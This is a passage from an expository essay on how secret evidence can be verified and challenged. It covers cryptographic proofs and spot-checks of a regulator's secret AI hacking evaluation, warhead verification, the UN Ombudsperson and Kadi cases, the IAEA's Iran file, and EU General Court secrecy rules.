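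The inspector chooses a reference warhead, perhaps from a missile in service. The country that owns it prepares two identical sets of detectors and secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If the reference would let 300 neutrons reach a detector, and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner loads 700. The inspector then randomly assigns one set to the reference and the other to the object being inspected. Each set goes behind its assigned item, and a neutron beam passes through both items.

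If the two match, every detector shows about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If the object is a fake, some totals will be wrong. The owner could load one set with false counts to disguise the fake, but would have to guess where the inspector will put it, and a wrong guess exposes the fraud. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Two years later, a team including Glaser and Goldston tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. The method can show that two objects match, but not that the reference object was a real warhead.

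Whoever runs a secret AI model can prove mathematically that it produced a given answer. They first commit to the model's parameters, then turn its calculations into equations and produce a short proof that the answer satisfies the equations. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues showed how a developer could use such proofs to back up a claimed test score for a secret model.

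Proofs for large models take a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 200 proofs would take 50 hours. But a model may run 100 times while it works on one hacking task, so the total would be 5,000 hours, or about seven months on one machine. More machines would shorten the wait, and better methods are making proofs faster. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds.

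Whoever makes the proof has to run the model on the tasks, and so must have both. If the developer makes it, the tasks can't be kept secret from the developer, as they could be with an enclave. A proof would be more useful to a regulator that already had the model and the tasks and wanted to convince the public. Similarly, SAS could have proved to Houston's teachers that it had applied one formula to everyone, but the proof would not have revealed whether someone had entered the wrong pupil's marks.

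### Checking 13 tasks

An expert can check the scoring in the invented case with less work. The score would fall below half if at least 25 of the model's 124 successes were false.

Suppose 25 of the 124 successes are false and 99 are sound. If the expert draws 13 tasks at random, the chance that the first is sound is 99/124. If it is, the chance for the second is 98/123, and so on to 87/112 for the thirteenth. Multiplying the 13 fractions gives a 0.045 chance that all are sound, so the check would find at least one false success about 95% of the time. With 24 false successes, which would put the score exactly at the limit, the chance of finding one is still about 95%.

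This assumes that the expert recognises every false success. If the expert misses one in five, the chance of finding an error falls to about 90%. The regulator must also commit to the records of all 124 tasks before the draw, and the numbers should come from a source neither side controls, such as a later public lottery. Otherwise the regulator could choose 13 tasks it knew were sound, or correct the records first.

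Finding one error would not prove the block was wrong. If only five successes were false, the model's true score would be 119, still well over the limit, but a check of 13 tasks would find at least one error about 43% of the time.

The hospital would need a larger check to challenge the regulator's approval of the second model, which solved 96 tasks. That model would exceed the limit if the regulator had wrongly counted five successes among its 104 failures. An expert would have to examine 46 of the failures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those five mistakes. Close decisions need the largest checks because fewer errors are enough to change them, and fewer errors are harder to find.

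### A correct score on the wrong test

Each method can settle only certain complaints about the test.

| Complaint | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The regulator changed the tasks after seeing the score | A commitment from before the test |
| The regulator tested an old version of the model | The developer's commitment to each version, with an enclave or a proof to show which one ran |
| The regulator counted failures as successes | An expert's check of randomly chosen tasks |
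| The developer would copy the tasks, or the regulator would copy the model | An enclave on a third party's premises |
| Solving the tasks doesn't make a model dangerous | None of these methods |

Smith considered whether the Houston scores were accurate separately from whether they measured teaching well. The teachers had also argued that they did not, because they were unstable and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. Even assuming these criticisms were right, Smith rejected the claim, because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its purpose, so governments may use "blunt tools". The teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores were related to a teacher's effect on test results.

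A court might well say the same about the hacking test. Even if the regulator committed to its tasks, ran them in an enclave and scored every one correctly, the score might still be a poor guide to real attacks. The tasks might also leave out the most damaging kinds of attack, so that a dangerous model passes. Specialists can debate how well the score predicts harm without seeing the tasks, but they need to know the test's methods. EFSA withheld that part of the rabbit studies.

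## How can an international body hear a challenge to evidence that states will not release?

A court can order a company to hand over its secrets, but an international body usually can't give such an order to a state. The United Nations has no intelligence service, so it relies on governments for intelligence. Under originator control, the government that supplied the material still decides who else may read it.

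National courts also face originator control, but they have power over the officials who hold the material another state has supplied. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told MI5 about their treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident they had detained. The Foreign Secretary had warned that the United States might share less intelligence if the paragraphs were published. The judges published them partly because an American court had already described the treatment publicly. Until Parliament later stopped courts from ordering disclosure of intelligence in claims of that type, a judge could order it over the supplying state's objection.

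An international body that published evidence a state had refused to release might never receive another document from that government. The body may not have a copy to publish, because a state can show a document to the body's staff without leaving one.

### A terrorism list without reasons

In 1999 the UN Security Council began freezing the assets of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, and it soon extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida. A committee of the Council's 15 member states keeps the list of sanctioned people and groups. After the attacks of September 2001, governments proposed many new names with hardly any explanation, and committee members at first had only 48 hours to object. Once people were listed, every UN member state had to freeze their assets and stop them from travelling.

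The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets two days later. Nobody told him why. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European judges must review the freeze even though the Security Council had required the EU to impose it. The judges accepted that officials could not warn Kadi beforehand, since he might have moved his money, but held that officials should have told him the grounds afterwards. The court left the freeze in place for three months so the EU could correct its procedure.

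The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and listed him again that November. The committee alleged that Kadi had helped found a charity connected with a forerunner of al-Qaida, and had hired a former associate of bin Laden to run its European offices. It also alleged that he had owned Albanian companies that passed money to extremists, and shares in a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack. Kadi denied supporting terrorism and answered each point.

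In its second ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) held that a listed person must receive at least the UN's summary of reasons. Judges must then check whether the reasons are true, as well as whether they would justify a listing. The Charity & Security Network, which represents charities affected by counter-terrorism rules, quotes the court as requiring that at least one reason sufficient in itself to support the decision be "substantiated".

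This test is fairly generous to officials. If they had proved that Kadi knowingly sent money to al-Qaida, the listing would have stood even if every other allegation had failed. But the court found the Albanian allegation too vague to answer, because it identified neither the companies nor the dates. The other allegations were specific enough, but no evidence supported them. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that the Commission had no supporting evidence to disclose, because it had only the UN's summary.

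The ruling leaves open the possibility that evidence existed. In 2012 an American judge upheld a separate US freeze on Kadi's assets after considering a record that included classified material. The European judges had no such material, and the government that held it was not a party to their case. The United States removed Kadi from its own list in 2014.

European judges could cancel the EU's freeze but had no power over the UN list. The UN committee had already removed Kadi from that list by the time of their second ruling. He had applied to an official whose post was created after he won his first case.

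### How the UN Ombudsperson hears a case

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, 15 months after the first Kadi ruling had shown that European courts might refuse to enforce the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments for and against removing a name, and every committee member had to agree before it was removed. In June 2011 the Council let the Ombudsperson make recommendations, and a recommended removal now takes effect unless states act to stop it.

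The UN Security Council (2024) set out the current procedure in resolution 2734:

1. For four months, the Ombudsperson collects information from the state that proposed the listing, other states involved, and the UN team that monitors the sanctions.
2. For the next two months, the Ombudsperson questions the listed person, if possible face to face, and takes the answers back to the states. Either period can be extended by up to two months.
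3. The Ombudsperson gives the committee a confidential report with a recommendation, presents it in person and answers members' questions.
4. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. If they disagree, any one of them can have the question sent to the full Council, which has another 60 days to decide.

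The listing stays if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it, unless a member state asks for removal and persuades the rest. If the committee rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons that respond to the listed person's main arguments.

The power to refer a case to the Council could undo much of this protection. The Council would vote on whether to remove the name, so a permanent member could probably veto the removal. But the UN Office of the Ombudsperson said on its website in 2024 that the committee had never overturned a recommendation. Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, came off the list under the automatic rule exactly 60 days after the Ombudsperson presented the report on his case on 23 December 2024.

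The Ombudsperson considers whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing now, not whether the committee made a mistake originally. This spares governments an embarrassing verdict on their past conduct and allows someone who has left a terrorist group to be removed from the list. But a person whom the committee listed wrongly may never receive an admission of the mistake.

### Removals, and who supplied the evidence

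Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in February 2022. Malanjum (2025) counted 112 petitions that the office had accepted, in *Письмо Омбудсмена от 28 марта 2025 года на имя Председателя Совета Безопасности*, the Russian text of one of his twice-yearly reports. The committee had decided 105 of them after a full review. It granted 72, or 69%, and so removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list.

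The success rate has fallen. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) reported 65 successes in its first 88 decisions (74%). That leaves only seven in the 17 decisions since then. The people with the strongest cases may have applied first, and 17 decisions are too few to show that the office has become stricter. Even so, 72 removals are strong evidence that the list contained many names the committee could no longer justify. Saura-Estapà, in *The UN Security Council Ombudsperson*, also judges the office highly effective despite its institutional shortcomings.

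The UN Office of the Ombudsperson can't order a state to provide information, so it negotiates access in advance. Its published list shows formal agreements with Austria and Romania and less formal arrangements with 19 other states. Britain signed in 2011 and France in 2012, but the United States signed only in November 2015, more than five years after the office began work. China and Russia, the other two permanent members of the Security Council, are not on the list.

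These arrangements allow states to share secrets but don't require them to. In six months of 2024, replies from the states that had proposed listings ranged from a bare opinion to detailed information (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). In the two cases that finished in that period, seven states did not reply.

A government that wants to keep a name on the list has a reason to show the Ombudsperson its evidence. Malanjum expected states to answer the listed person's account with more than the published summary. He based his recommendation only on what he had gathered and did not assume that the committee had once seen stronger evidence.

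A state has less reason to show its evidence to the listed person than to the Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson may not disclose confidential information without the written consent of the state that supplied it. Suppose a government reports privately that a man met a recruiter in a certain café. The Ombudsperson can ask him about his travels that year, but can't mention the café unless the government consents. British special advocates have the same difficulty once they have read closed material, although the Ombudsperson can keep talking to the person afterwards.

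Since 2024, the listed person has received a redacted copy of the full report instead of only a summary. Malanjum called the redacted copy a nearly complete overview of the information and reasoning. But it arrives after the committee has decided, so it helps mainly with a second petition, which the Ombudsperson accepts only if it includes additional relevant information.

### An office that states can starve

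The Ombudsperson must not take instructions from any government but depends on the UN Secretariat for staff, travel money and a contract. Malanjum complained that he lacked full autonomy and that his consultancy contract had become less secure. In one case he had to cancel interviews with the listed person and a character witness because the UN was short of cash and had not funded the trip. The committee extended his deadline by two months, and the UN found the money in time for him to make the trip before the new deadline. Slow translation also delayed reports and therefore decisions.

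In March 2025 Malanjum gave notice that he would resign that October. His predecessor, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, had also resigned. The Sun Newspaper's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson* reports that a judge from Cameroon has since taken the post. The office has no deputy, and it stood empty for almost a year after a departure in 2017. The Council must also keep renewing the office's mandate, which now runs to June 2027 (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2734*).

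The committee's chair puts the Ombudsperson's reports on the agenda, but by August members had still not agreed who would chair the sanctions committees for 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026), which monitors the Council's work. It also quoted France's complaint in February that the committee had added only one name in three years. Governments may hesitate to propose names that they will later have to defend, though rivalry among the Council's members is at least as likely to explain why so few have been added.

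The Ombudsperson hears requests only from people on the al-Qaida and Islamic State list. People on the UN's other sanctions lists must apply through an office called the Focal Point, which does not issue recommendations that take effect by default.

Even for those who can use it, the Ombudsperson is not a court and can only make recommendations. The EU judges said in the second Kadi ruling that the procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, had proposed in 2012 that the Ombudsperson should make final decisions, but the Council has never agreed. Its members might reply that states share secrets with the Ombudsperson partly because they keep the power to decide, and that the Ombudsperson's lack of this power is less important than it looks because the committee has a record of following the recommendations.

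### Iran and the documents it could not keep

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had to assess Iran using evidence supplied by another country. In 2005 the United States gave the agency access to documents reportedly from a laptop taken out of Iran. They described three projects, which the agency called the "alleged studies": one on green salt, a uranium compound; one on testing high explosives and detonators; and one on redesigning a missile's nose cone, apparently to hold a nuclear warhead.

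The agency asked Iran to explain the documents but could not show Iran all of them. The agency said in its May 2008 report that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. It had seen some other documents but was not allowed to keep them. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director, urged the states that had supplied the material to let him share more of it.

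Iran replied that the documents were forgeries. It argued that anyone can alter an electronic file and that the papers lacked the security markings a secret project would have used. It agreed that some of the facts were accurate, but said that the work had civilian or conventional military purposes.

Iran's claim of forgery was worth taking seriously. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Within weeks, the agency's staff found that the letters were fake, partly because one carried the signature of a minister who had left office years before its date. The staff could do this because they had copies to compare with public records. Iran could see only some pages of the alleged studies, so it could not check them as thoroughly.

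The IAEA therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the laptop. By November 2011 it had information from more than ten countries, satellite images, the results of its own inquiries and an interview with a member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran nuclear technology. It found the material credible overall because the technical details, names and dates were consistent. Iran had also shown inspectors the original of a letter that appeared in the file with handwritten notes on it. The original linked the file to a real Iranian document but could not prove who had added the notes.

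Agreement among ten countries means less if several of them got their information from the same source. The IAEA could ask each country where its information came from, but outsiders could not check the answers. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, argued publicly that the case was weaker than the report suggested.

In its final assessment of December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills, and it found no credible sign of the work after 2009. It also found that the green-salt design was technically flawed and of lower quality than what Iran already had in its declared programme. So the agency accepted only part of the file, and it had taken ten years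 to reach that position.

Iran had no court in which to challenge the assessment. The IAEA's board of 35 governments closed its inquiry that December as part of a wider nuclear deal. Iran's inspection agreement with the agency allows arbitration of some disputes, but not of the most serious finding the board can make, that the agency cannot verify that Iran has kept nuclear material out of weapons. But unlike an individual on a sanctions list, Iran could bargain, because it controlled access to the sites and people that inspectors wanted to see.

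### Secret evidence in the EU General Court

The General Court, which hears challenges to EU sanctions before any appeal to the Court of Justice, ruled on a case of originator control in 2008. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had frozen the funds of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The Council relied partly on information from France, which would not let the judges see all of it. The court annulled the decision, holding that the Council could not base a freeze on material that a member state refused to show the court.

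This rule works like the choice that British judges gave the Home Secretary over control orders, except that one government holds the secret and another institution loses the case. Seven years later, the court adopted a procedure that might let the EU defend such a decision without giving the evidence to the other side. Article 105 of its 2015 rules works as follows:

- The party with the secret gives it to the court separately and explains why disclosure would harm the security of the EU or its members, or their international relations.
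- The judges decide whether the material is relevant and really needs to be secret. If it doesn't need to be secret and the party still refuses to disclose it, they ignore it.
- If it does, they weigh the need for secrecy against the other side's right to a fair hearing. They can order a summary that contains the essential content.
- If even a summary is impossible and the material is essential to the case, they may rely on it as far as strictly necessary. They must take into account that the other side could not answer it.

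The procedure has no special advocate, so the judges would have to find the weaknesses in the secret evidence themselves. The last rule is also in some tension with the ZZ ruling, in which the Court of Justice required that a man barred from Britain be told the essence of the grounds. Judges could reconcile the two by disclosing the grounds and withholding only the supporting evidence.

The procedure took effect at the end of 2016, once the court had adopted security rules for handling the documents. No published judgment from its first several years relied on it. One likely reason is that EU officials often support sanctions with news articles and other public sources, which they can disclose. Another is that they would still need permission from the government that supplied a secret document before sending it to the court in Luxembourg.

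### Making a refusal cost something

| | UN Ombudsperson | IAEA and Iran | EU General Court, Article 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secret evidence | The Ombudsperson, if the state agrees | Agency staff, sometimes without keeping copies | The judges, if the owner agrees |
| Who can answer it | The listed person, through questions that reveal no secret | Iran, for the documents the agency could show or describe | The other party, from a summary if the judges order one |
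| Who makes the final decision | The committee or the Security Council | The board of governments | The court, subject to appeal |
| What happens if the state withholds it | The name may come off the list | The agency looks for other evidence | The judges decide without it |

The General Court's decisions are the most independent, but that does little good if governments withhold their evidence. The Ombudsperson has less formal power but has probably seen more secret evidence, since many governments have agreed to share it and the office can't publish it against their wishes. Iran was in the weakest position in 2008, when it had to explain documents it couldn't examine properly, while the states that supplied them risked little by refusing to share more.

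The default outcome therefore matters a great deal. Before 2011, a government could keep someone on the UN list by doing nothing, but since then it may lose the listing if it doesn't act. The change required no power to seize documents and left originator control intact. If a removal turns out to be a mistake, the committee can relist the person, although he may have moved his money by then.

An international body can also rely less on the state holding the secret evidence by gathering its own. Suppose a regulator asks other countries to block a model that solved 124 (62%) of its 200 secret hacking tasks, but won't show them the tasks. The body could write 100 new tasks and ask the developer for access to the model. If the model solved 62 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 72%, so the result would support the regulator's claim without anyone seeing the original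 tasks. If it solved 30, the regulator would have to explain the difference or let someone examine its tasks. The developer would have reason to cooperate if it thought the regulator was wrong, and the body could show it the new tasks afterwards without asking any government's permission.
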